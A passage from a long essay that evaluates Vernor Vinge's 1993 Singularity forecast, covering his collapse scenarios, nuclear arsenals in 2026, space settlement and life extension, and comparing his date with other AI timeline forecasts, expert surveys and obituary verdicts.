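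Vinge called the worst of the three paths "A Return to MADness", after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side should keep enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked, so that neither gains by starting a war. In this future, environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation. They fight the war on one "bad afternoon", and the line runs back across the top of the diagram as the population collapses. The survivors fall back to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge was sceptical of the best-known 1980s claims that smoke from burning cities would cause a deadly nuclear winter, but he thought the effects of an all-out exchange were very uncertain.

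Vinge's optimistic alternative was "The Golden Age", which he compared with Gunther Stent's vision. In this scenario, the population peacefully declines to about three billion, everyone enjoys a high standard of living, and education and the internet help ordinary people behave more wisely than their leaders. Much later the population grows again, because people conclude that a large happy population is better than a small one. Vinge thought the species would probably become something greater within 20,000 to 50,000 years, even without a Singularity.

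Falling birth rates have since made the decline in population easier to believe. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If women then had 1.5 children each on average, the population would fall to three billion in a little over a century. It is much less clear that people would become wiser. Vinge's host saw the right kind of tolerance in Wikipedia, but later social networks were not much like it.

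In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age. He expected a huge disaster sooner or later, even with the best planning, because the Earth is changeable and human technology can be terribly destructive.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If the chance of a disaster big enough to bring down civilisation is 1 in 1,000 each year, we should expect about twenty in 20,000 years, and the chance of avoiding them all is about two in a billion. To have an even chance, people would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 29,000 and keep it there for all 20,000 years, which is longer than farming has existed.

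The arithmetic leaves out how bad each collapse would be and how long recovery would take. Vinge said people knew almost nothing about either, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone. His diagram can show the depth of a collapse, but it has no time axis, so a fifty-year recovery looks the same as a five-thousand-year one.

### Nuclear war as luck

Vinge returned to nuclear war six years later, when the website Edge asked its contributors what people should be worried about. In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) argued that war between great powers was the one danger that was both likely within a few decades and able to destroy civilisation. He put the superpowers' survival in the twentieth century down to luck more than wisdom, though he knew many readers thought that century had settled the matter, since a nuclear war benefits no one and both superpowers had been desperate to avoid it.

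He gave two reasons. Rivalries and alliances can, over decades, draw countries into a war that none of them intended, as happened in 1914. Automatic systems can also act within minutes, before anyone has had time to think. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

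Surviving the Cold War is weak evidence that it was safe. If the chance of nuclear war was 0.1% a year, humanity had a 96% chance of avoiding one in the 45 years from 1946 to 1990. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one was 64%, and at 3% it was still 25%. Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 3% equally likely should have ended the period about 79% confident in the lower figure and still given the higher one about a 21% chance.

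Vinge added that technology usually alarms us because a few people who want to destroy things can undo the work of the many who build them. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), he argued, the builders themselves are the danger, because hundreds of thousands of ingenious people, backed by the wealth of the most powerful nations, work on making a war unsurvivable.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

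Vinge expected the public to notice if full-scale planning for such a war returned. Several signs of such planning had appeared by late 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement about what should replace the treaty. The six months passed without a successor. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

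In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same vow 41 years earlier, and that the new declaration named none of the wars then going on.

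Military stockpiles of nuclear warheads are growing slowly. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that they held 9,745 warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. The total including retired warheads was 12,187 and still falling, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling old ones. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that publishes these estimates, expected new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. It also estimated that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert.

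The world's nuclear stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. If they grew by 130 warheads a year, they would take more than four centuries to return to that level. But a country can become more dangerous without building any warheads, by deploying more of those it already has. According to SIPRI figures in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), the United States and Russia each had around 3,700 to 4,400 warheads in their stockpiles and just over 1,700 deployed. Both could load many more onto missiles and bombers now that no treaty prevents it.

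Vinge also asked how the danger changes when more than two countries are involved. Al Jazeera's *Nuclear risks rise as powers expand and modernise arsenals* (2026) reports that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year. It is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, but a third large arsenal would remove an obvious stopping point for an arms race. Two rivals can agree to have equal numbers, but three cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. If A must have at least B + C, and B at least A + C, then C must be zero. Governments could stop well short of such a race, since deterrence only requires enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, but military planners don't always accept this.

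So Vinge was right to expect the danger to return, although in 2026 it was far smaller than in the 1980s. MAD itself had never gone away, but the limits on it had disappeared.

### Whether a fallen civilisation could recover

Vinge was more hopeful about the aftermath of a collapse than about avoiding one. In the Lightspeed interview he said survivors would have a great advantage over people of 10,000 years ago, because they would know civilisation is possible. They would also have better materials. Earlier generations have used up many of the richest ores, but the metal would be concentrated in ruined cities, where survivors could take steel beams straight from the buildings.

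Vinge had adopted an even more optimistic view from another novelist, David Weber, that if anyone survived, some areas would have the technology of 1800 to 1900 within one human lifetime, though the population would take a long time to recover. But he also said that even a fairly mild collapse would almost certainly kill him and the interviewer, and that some disasters might leave no survivors or no way back.

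Vinge accepted one objection to recovery after a collapse, that people have already burned the easily reached fossil fuels. He may have conceded too much about a first recovery. The world still has more than a century's supply of coal at today's rate of use, some of it in open mines near the surface. A recovering society could also make iron with charcoal, as Brazil still does for some of its iron. The objection is stronger against the Wheel of Time, in which civilisation recovers again and again, because each new industrial age would use up more of the coal until later ones had none.

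In a paper on social collapse, the economist Robin Hanson offered a reason to doubt that a collapse would stop at a convenient level. He compared it to slipping on the stairs, where the main danger is that the first slip causes a second, and so on to the bottom. A modern economy is vulnerable in this way because each specialist depends on thousands of others. A chip engineer without electricity, for example, has no special advantage as a farmer. Vinge's steel beams would still be there, but people struggling to grow food might not use them for generations, and by then nobody would remember how things used to work.

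History can't settle the question, because every past collapse was regional and other civilisations survived elsewhere. *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* points out that most research on such catastrophes is about preventing them and neglects the survivors. In 2007 Vinge could name only a few books on the subject, including his own novel, and wished for better ones.

### Longer lives

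One of Vinge's two main remedies was to extend human life, which he called possibly one of the most important undertakings for humanity's long-term safety. People who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about what happens then, and eventually some people would also remember the distant past. He suggested that early humans gained something similar from tribe members who lived to between 35 and 65.

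Vinge expected upheaval in a society full of old people. The usual objection is that such a society would stagnate, but he replied that this describes the frail old people we know, and that nobody has met old people with young bodies. In Costello, *A singularity sensation*, an interview for Stanford's medical magazine, he said that the old already have most of the money, and that society could turn upside down if 80-year-olds had the energy of 50-year-olds. People under 50 would probably resent it. He still thought advice from people aged 200 or 300 would make humanity more likely to survive.

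People could reach such ages without being immortal if they stayed as resilient as the young. In rich countries, roughly one young adult in a thousand dies each year. If that rate never rose with age, about 82% of young adults would live another 200 years and half would live almost another 700. Vinge thought lives of a thousand years were probably achievable without a Singularity, but he feared that after 100,000 years a human mind might become a "repeating tape loop".

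Medicine had made little progress towards this by 2026. The longest confirmed human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Vinge also didn't deal with the most serious political problem. Death now removes every dictator eventually, but a ruler who stayed young for 300 years might use the long view Vinge hoped for to hold on to power.

### Settlements off Earth

Vinge's other remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements in space, which he called humanity's best hope for long-term survival. They would provide a refuge and also let people compare civilisations. Doctors learned much of what they know about heart disease by following thousands of residents of the American town of Framingham for decades, but we have only one civilisation to study, so we can't tell which of its habits are deadly. Over thousands of years, settlements could report to one another on what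 had worked and what had destroyed their neighbours.

Some critics said that space distracts from cleaning up the Earth. Vinge replied that anyone relying on the kindness of "Mother Earth" must be ignoring twentieth-century science. He conceded that somebody else might already be living out there. Others thought there was nowhere to go. He suggested that the asteroid belt might offer more wealth than the Earth, and that the stars are not too far away over a long enough period. At 1% of the speed of light, the nearest one is about 420 years away, less than half of a thousand-year life.

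Vinge took the danger of cheap spaceflight more seriously, because anything moving at orbital speed can be a weapon. At 7.8 kilometres per second, each kilogram carries about 30 million joules, seven times as much energy as the same mass of TNT. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would take about 2,000 tonnes, almost five times the mass of the International Space Station. His comparison with weapons that could damage a city therefore slightly overstates the danger from rockets, but not from asteroids. An asteroid 100 metres across, moving at 20 kilometres per second, carries as much energy as the largest hydrogen bombs. Vinge expected people to keep a very close watch on anyone who moved an asteroid.

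The obstacle in 2007 was the price of reaching orbit, which Vinge put at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, the same as in 1980. He called talk of sending people into space at such prices a "gold-plated sham" and urged the public to reject any major programme that did not first aim to cut the price at least tenfold.

| Launch to low orbit | Dollars per kilogram at the time | In 2007 dollars |
|---|---|---|
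| Vinge's range, 2007 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Vinge's condition | – | 500 to 1,000 |
| NASA's SLS rocket, auditors' estimate, 2022 | 23,000 | 16,000 |
| SpaceX's Falcon 9, list price, 2025 | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| SpaceX's own cost to relaunch a used Falcon 9, 2020 | 940 | 750 |

The figures assume full rockets, and the last is based on Elon Musk's statement that a relaunch cost SpaceX about $15 million, excluding development and overheads. Customers were paying between a half and a quarter of what Vinge described, well short of his condition. SpaceX itself may have met the condition when launching its own satellites, but it had few competitors and little reason to pass the savings on to customers. Its much larger Starship, designed to be fully reusable, would easily beat Vinge's target if it flew as cheaply as Musk hoped.

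Vinge had suggested several ways to bring launch prices down, including prizes, a return by NASA to basic research, and government promises to buy a fixed amount of launch capacity at a fixed price. He feared that a military arms race was the most likely way for prices to fall, but something close to the guaranteed purchases worked. In December 2008 NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights to the space station, which kept the company going while it developed the Falcon 9.

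Cheap launches would not make a settlement self-sufficient. When eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2 in Arizona in 1991, the oxygen fell so low that their managers had to pump more in. Everyone in orbit still depends on supplies from Earth. A settlement would also depend on chips for its air and water, so its people would be the first to die in "The Machines Stop". Until it could make its own chips, it could outlive Earth's civilisation only as long as its spare parts lasted.

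### What advanced AI changes

Vinge's three scenarios from 2007 all assume that software never works. By 2026 it worked very well, which makes the scenarios less likely in the form he described. But their disasters don't depend on that assumption, and a nuclear war could interrupt successful AI research as easily as it could follow a failure. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the total risk from 2027 to 2030 would be about 4%, a much smaller source of uncertainty than how quickly AI will improve.

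AI could raise that risk. According to The News, SIPRI's researchers believed in 2026 that nuclear forces used AI only for supporting tasks such as maintenance and monitoring, not for decisions about launches or targets. But the false alarm of 1983 began in a monitoring system, and Petrov had to decide whether to trust it. A government that expected to lose a race to build superhuman AI might also attack before the race ended.

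He had also told Reason that, without a Singularity, technology would eventually let anyone "having a bad hair day" devastate continents. AI may create that danger sooner, even if a Singularity does follow. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added stricter safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

More capable machines, however, might relieve the shortages and environmental stress that Vinge expected to drive nations back to confrontation. He also thought that superhuman machines would keep people as a backup, since humans can function without a network. Vinge answered "About four hours" when Brand asked how long machines might be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them.

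AI could help most with recovery from a collapse. Vinge pictured the heroes of his Wheel of Time scenario as archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who search ruins for lost techniques. By 2026 anyone could download a language model that ran on a good laptop, and a survivor with a solar panel could ask it how to smelt iron or treat an infection. Some of its answers would be wrong, so survivors would have to test them. They would also have to copy the good ones onto paper, because the laptop would probably fail within a couple of decades, long before anybody could make a new chip.

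## How the forecast compares with others

Vinge's date is easier to check than his scenarios. Others have predicted dates for human-level or superhuman machines, both before and after 1993, and some of those dates have passed.

### Good, Moravec and Kurzweil

Vinge quoted I. J. Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. None existed even at the end of 2026. The two men were forecasting almost the same event as each defined it, but Good claimed little confidence. If "more probable than not" meant a 60% chance, for example, forecasts made with that confidence should be wrong about four times in ten.

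Hans Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had changed his forecast several times before Vinge used it. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings could link a million microprocessors into a brain-sized computer in about ten years. By the end of the decade nobody had started one, and he estimated about 20 years, provided that AI got as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he no longer counted on special funding and based his forecast on when ordinary computers would become cheap enough, which moved the date to between 2020 and 2030. The dates slipped mainly because nobody would pay for the machine, though in the 2020s AI companies spent far more than he had asked for in 1974.

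Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) gives 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer with enough power for human-level AI. Some readers treat this as his date for human-level AI itself. Others say 2028, based on a passage where he predicts human equivalence in 40 years, but readers disagree about whether he meant machines that think like people or just affordable machines with enough power to do so. He expected the robots of about 2038 to reason astonishingly better than people but to see and move only about as well, so he put superhuman reasoning in robots some years later than Vinge did. By 2026 machines were better at reasoning than at seeing and moving, but it is too early to judge his date for the robots.

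Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2005 he predicted that his version of the singularity, in which people merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent, would come in 2045. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that he still stood by both dates in September 2026.

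Orf (2026) writes in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* that Kurzweil tied 2029 to the first technology capable of a trillion operations per second. That can't be right, because a supercomputer reached that speed in 1996. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil put the brain at 20,000 trillion operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. A $1,999 graphics card from 2025 was about 180 times too slow. He was much too optimistic about cheap hardware, but his date for human-level AI could still be right.

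Machines have already passed short versions of his test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a machine for five minutes, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a much harder version, with two-hour interviews, which runs until the end of 2029. A machine could pass that version by talking as well as a person, while the singularity Kurzweil predicts for 2045 goes far beyond a single superhuman mind. On his timeline, Vinge's event would fall somewhere between 2029 and 2045.

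### The joke about twenty years

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. A forecast of that length makes a researcher's work seem important, but nobody will check it until most of the researcher's career has passed.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke on 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from writing since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. When a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. When a forecaster mentioned only superintelligent AI, he used that date unadjusted.

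The joke was partly true. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had followed much the same pattern. The paper also reported that experts chose such dates about as often as amateurs did (21 of 62 cases against 13 of 33), and concluded that expertise added nothing.

That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column that supposedly identified experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted again with people sorted by occupation:

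| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, but the numbers are small and don't show which group was more accurate. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

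People who publish a date may also be unusually optimistic. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled several dozen computer scientists, and most thought human-level machines would take at least 50 years. The database seems to count the whole poll as one prediction.

Vinge's forecast fits the 16-to-25-year pattern under Armstrong's rule, which gives a date of 2017, the midpoint of 2005 and 2030 rounded down. That was 24 years ahead in 1993. The forecast would fall outside the range if measured by his 2030 deadline, which was 37 years away, or by his statement that he believed the event would happen within thirty years.

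Vinge's forecast also fits another theory tested in the paper, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993, an American man of 48, Vinge's age, could expect to live until about 2021, which is within five years of the midpoint of Vinge's forecast range. Only 12 of the 55 predictions in that test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory explains very little.

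A better test of the joke is whether a forecaster postpones the date as it approaches. Vinge kept his date fixed, so it was 37 years away in 1993 and 12 years away in 2018.

### How expert opinion moved

Surveys can include people who would never publish a date of their own. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the combined forecasts. The researchers saw an even chance by 2061 when surveyed in 2016, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023. The thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys came after the release of ChatGPT.

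When Vinge repeated his 2030 deadline in 2018, it was 31 years earlier than the experts' most recent estimate at the time. The experts also doubted that superhuman machines would quickly follow human-level ones. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

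The Forecasting Research Institute has since assembled a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the panel from April and May 2026. The survey's milestone was a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The milestone also requires more than half of the panel to agree that such a system exists.

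The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so the experts thought it unlikely that anyone would meet this standard by Vinge's deadline of 2030.

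The panel has been too cautious about some nearer events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, and AI did it the next year. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by December the longest software task any AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

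Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from 80,000 Hours, the careers charity Todd co-founded, takes a similar view of the leaders and suggests that they may be wrong by only a few years. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and it mostly covers abilities that are easy to measure, so a group that forecast those well could still be wrong about how long the rest will take.

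### Forecasts of superhuman AI by 2030

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes detailed AI forecasts, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They meant an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a milestone very close to Vinge's. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

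The group had changed its forecasts quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had described one member, Brendan Halstead, as 60% confident that AI would replace human programmers by January 2030, an easier milestone than superintelligence. In January, another member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive before 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. Large changes can be reasonable when the evidence is surprising, but they suggest that the November dates could move again.

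The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. He had watched AI improve at problems with checkable answers and concluded that it would improve at AI research next.

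Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's report in an earlier explanation of it, but he didn't think it supported these dates. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long wait usually argue that a superhuman AI researcher would still need data from other fields, which could be slow to collect. METR's evidence doesn't address that argument. The same doubt applies to Vinge's date, since his definition covers those other fields too.

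Forecasters can disagree less than their headline dates suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%.

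### Quiggin's economic argument

The Australian economist John Quiggin is more sceptical. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), he jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Most of the post repeats *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil that he published under the name John Q. He had reposted it once before, in *Singularity review repost* (2012), and saw little need to change it.

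His argument depends on how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, e. If e stays constant and P is the price, then:

total spending on computing is proportional to P^(1−e)

If the price of computing falls tenfold and the price elasticity of demand, e, is 1.2, spending on computing rises by about 60%, and it takes up a growing share of the economy. If e is 0.8, spending falls by about 37%, and computing eventually becomes almost free while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Spending stays the same only if e is exactly 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge and thought e had so far been slightly above 1.

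He suggested that e might stay close to 1 because most problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where cheaper computing brings only steady gains. Weather forecasting follows the same rule as Vinge's Counterpoint to Moore's Law.

In late November, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied the argument to the AI boom. If superintelligent agents emerged, AI would take over the economy. If they didn't, AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unchanged, and investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. Quiggin found the second outcome a little more plausible but said nobody could be sure.

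Quiggin's argument is mainly about economic growth, and a superhuman mind could exist before it had much effect on the economy. The argument still matters for Vinge's date because weak demand in 2027 or 2028 could reduce spending on larger training runs. The comparison with fusion is weaker, because Kurzweil's singularity was 40 years away when Quiggin first reviewed it and 19 years away when he called it postponed.

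### Why the milestones matter

Forecasters who give different dates are often predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes four: when a machine gains a given ability, when it affects the physical world, when humans drop out of AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Vinge's window covers the first event, and his remark about the end of the human era is closer to the last.

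| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far surpasses the cleverest human at everything intellectual | More likely than not by 2000 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Does every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
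| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The 2026 panel's milestone is stricter about the quality of work than the 2023 survey's, because a machine must beat very good professionals and most of the panel must agree that it does. It is looser about cost and leaves out physical work. It is also looser than Vinge's definition, because a machine could fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in every occupation and still meet it.

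The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the event it asks about. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, and when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, but researchers put them almost 70 years apart. The survey also asked about the first milestone in two ways. Researchers asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away on average. Those asked for the chance by particular years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away.

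Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group who forecast the same milestone as the 2023 survey, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of them expected it by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. People worried about AI were probably more likely to take part, so the group's median can't represent the whole field.

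### Whether a hit would show skill

If superhuman intelligence arrives by 2030, Vinge will have been right when most experts were wrong. One way to measure how much credit he would deserve is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, then:

score = (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

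The score rewards people for reporting their real beliefs. Someone who is 70% sure and says so should expect an average score of 0.21. If the same person says 90% instead, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%.

If Vinge's "surprised" meant a 90% chance that the event would happen within the window, he will score 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. His score would be different for another question, such as whether the event would happen by the end of 2026. Spreading the 90% evenly across the window and adding 5% for the years before 2005 gives an 81% chance by that date. The event didn't happen, so he scores 0.66 on that question.

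The window's width also makes a hit less impressive. With the same even spread, each year gets only about 3.5%, whereas a forecast that put 90% on 2027 to 2031 would give each of those years 18%. If the event came in 2029, both forecasts would score 0.01 on their own windows, although the narrower one gave the correct year five times as much probability. But a narrow window would have been hard to justify in 1993, and Vinge was right not to claim more precision than he had.

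A single success is weak evidence of skill. If one forecaster in ten is skilled and right 90% of the time, while the rest guess and are right 30% of the time, one correct forecast raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 10% to 25%. Five correct forecasts on unrelated questions raise it to 96%. Vinge made only one famous forecast with a date, and restatements of it don't count as new forecasts.

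So many people made forecasts that some would probably have come close by chance. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that predictions of human-level AI differ by about a century. If 95 people picked years at random from a century, about five of them would land within two years of the event, whenever it came. Few people remember the forecasts that failed in the 1970s, but they remember Vinge's partly because his date still looks good.

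Vinge's reasons are better evidence than the forecast's success alone, because people can check them separately. Armstrong and Sotala object to arguments that infer AI directly from faster computers. Such arguments work only if AI takes hard work but no new insight, and it is very hard to predict when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which they guessed was probably not close to a solution. Vinge allowed for false starts in software, but he gave no argument that researchers would find the right ideas by 2030. He had also expected amplifying human minds to be the easier route to superhuman intelligence.

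Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a forecasting model by changing a part of history that the model leaves out and checking whether the model still works. Vinge's model left out how much companies would spend. At about $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a typical rental price in 2025, $10 million buys roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of late 2026 used about 140 times as much. If developers had stuck to $10 million and waited for prices to halve every 18 months, they would have reached that much compute around 2036, six years after Vinge's forecast window ends. Vinge was right to focus on hardware, but if superhuman intelligence arrives by 2030, it will probably be because companies spent money on a scale he did not predict.

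## What was written about the forecast after Vinge's death

Vinge died with almost seven years of his window left, so nobody who wrote about him in March 2024 could give a final verdict on the forecast, and most didn't attempt one. The novelist John Scalzi, in a blog post quoted in Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*, wrote that the Singularity had become so familiar that it felt as if it had "just existed ambiently". In the *In Memoriam* published by SFWA, an association of science-fiction writers, Cat Rambo called Vinge's work prescient but didn't name a prediction. David Brin, the friend who announced the death and whom Ars Technica quoted in its obituary, remembered Vinge's optimism and a question he often asked, "What if we succeed?" The passage that LessWrong readers discussed under *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term technological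 singularity* (2024) summarizes the idea as AI "soon" surpassing humans and gives no year.

Three people who had known or interviewed Vinge came closer to judging him. Max More reprinted the 1997 answer about the dates without assessing it, though he thought the world of Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* was "very nearly here". David Orban wrote that explaining AI to politicians and the public, which he and Vinge had discussed in 2008, was more urgent than ever. Brad Templeton (2024), in *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024*, wrote that Vinge was born "late enough to predict it but too soon to reach it". He was referring to "any singularity that comes", which leaves open whether one will.

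### Opposite verdicts on the same sentence

Two publications judged the forecast and reached opposite conclusions. Both quoted the abstract's sentence about having the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The New York Times wrote, in the obituary that Artdaily reprinted, "That prediction has not come true". Popular Science wrote that Vinge's visions had arguably come true "almost to the exact year", citing the AI industry's rapid progress. It added that many critics had argued, often convincingly, that artificial general intelligence was still out of reach or even impossible.

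Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, is harsher about the forecast. Its entry for Vinge quotes the same sentence, gives the predicted arrival as 2023, and marks the case as closed because thirty years passed without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era.

The case that Vinge was nearly right depends on GPT-4. Vinge gave his talk on 30 and 31 March 1993, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, sixteen days before the thirty years were up. Eight days after the release, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Andy Matuschak, who designs software for learning, called it a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". He thought it matched a typical well-educated teenager, and often did much better, on almost any intellectual task short enough to fit in its memory.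 In June 2024 Krešo Josić said in *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, a University of Houston radio piece, that the era of intelligent machines had arrived.

None of them claimed that GPT-4 was superhuman. They were using a lower threshold than the people who called the forecast a failure, and the two sides were often thinking of different sentences as well. Combining three of Vinge's sentences from 1993 with two thresholds gives six verdicts:

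| What Vinge wrote in 1993 | If a well-educated teenager's level on short tasks is enough | If the machine must surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension |
|---|---|---|
| People will have the means within thirty years | Came true in March 2023 | Unknown until somebody builds such a mind |
| He believes the creation will occur within thirty years | Came true in March 2023 | Failed in March 2023 |
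| He will be surprised if it happens before 2005 or after 2030 | Came true | Open until the end of 2030 |

The lower threshold is too low to test Vinge's forecast, because he always distinguished human-level machines from superhuman ones. The right-hand column is the fairer test. By that test, the archive's verdict is correct but based on the wrong quotation. Vinge did believe, wrongly, that superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023, but he stated that belief in a different sentence from the one quoted. The archive's verdict on the human era is too strict, because Vinge expected that era to end "shortly after" the thirty years, not within them.

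The New York Times had less reason to be so definite, because it was judging Vinge's claim that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Nobody can check that claim until such an intelligence exists.

### *Rainbows End* as a forecast of 2025

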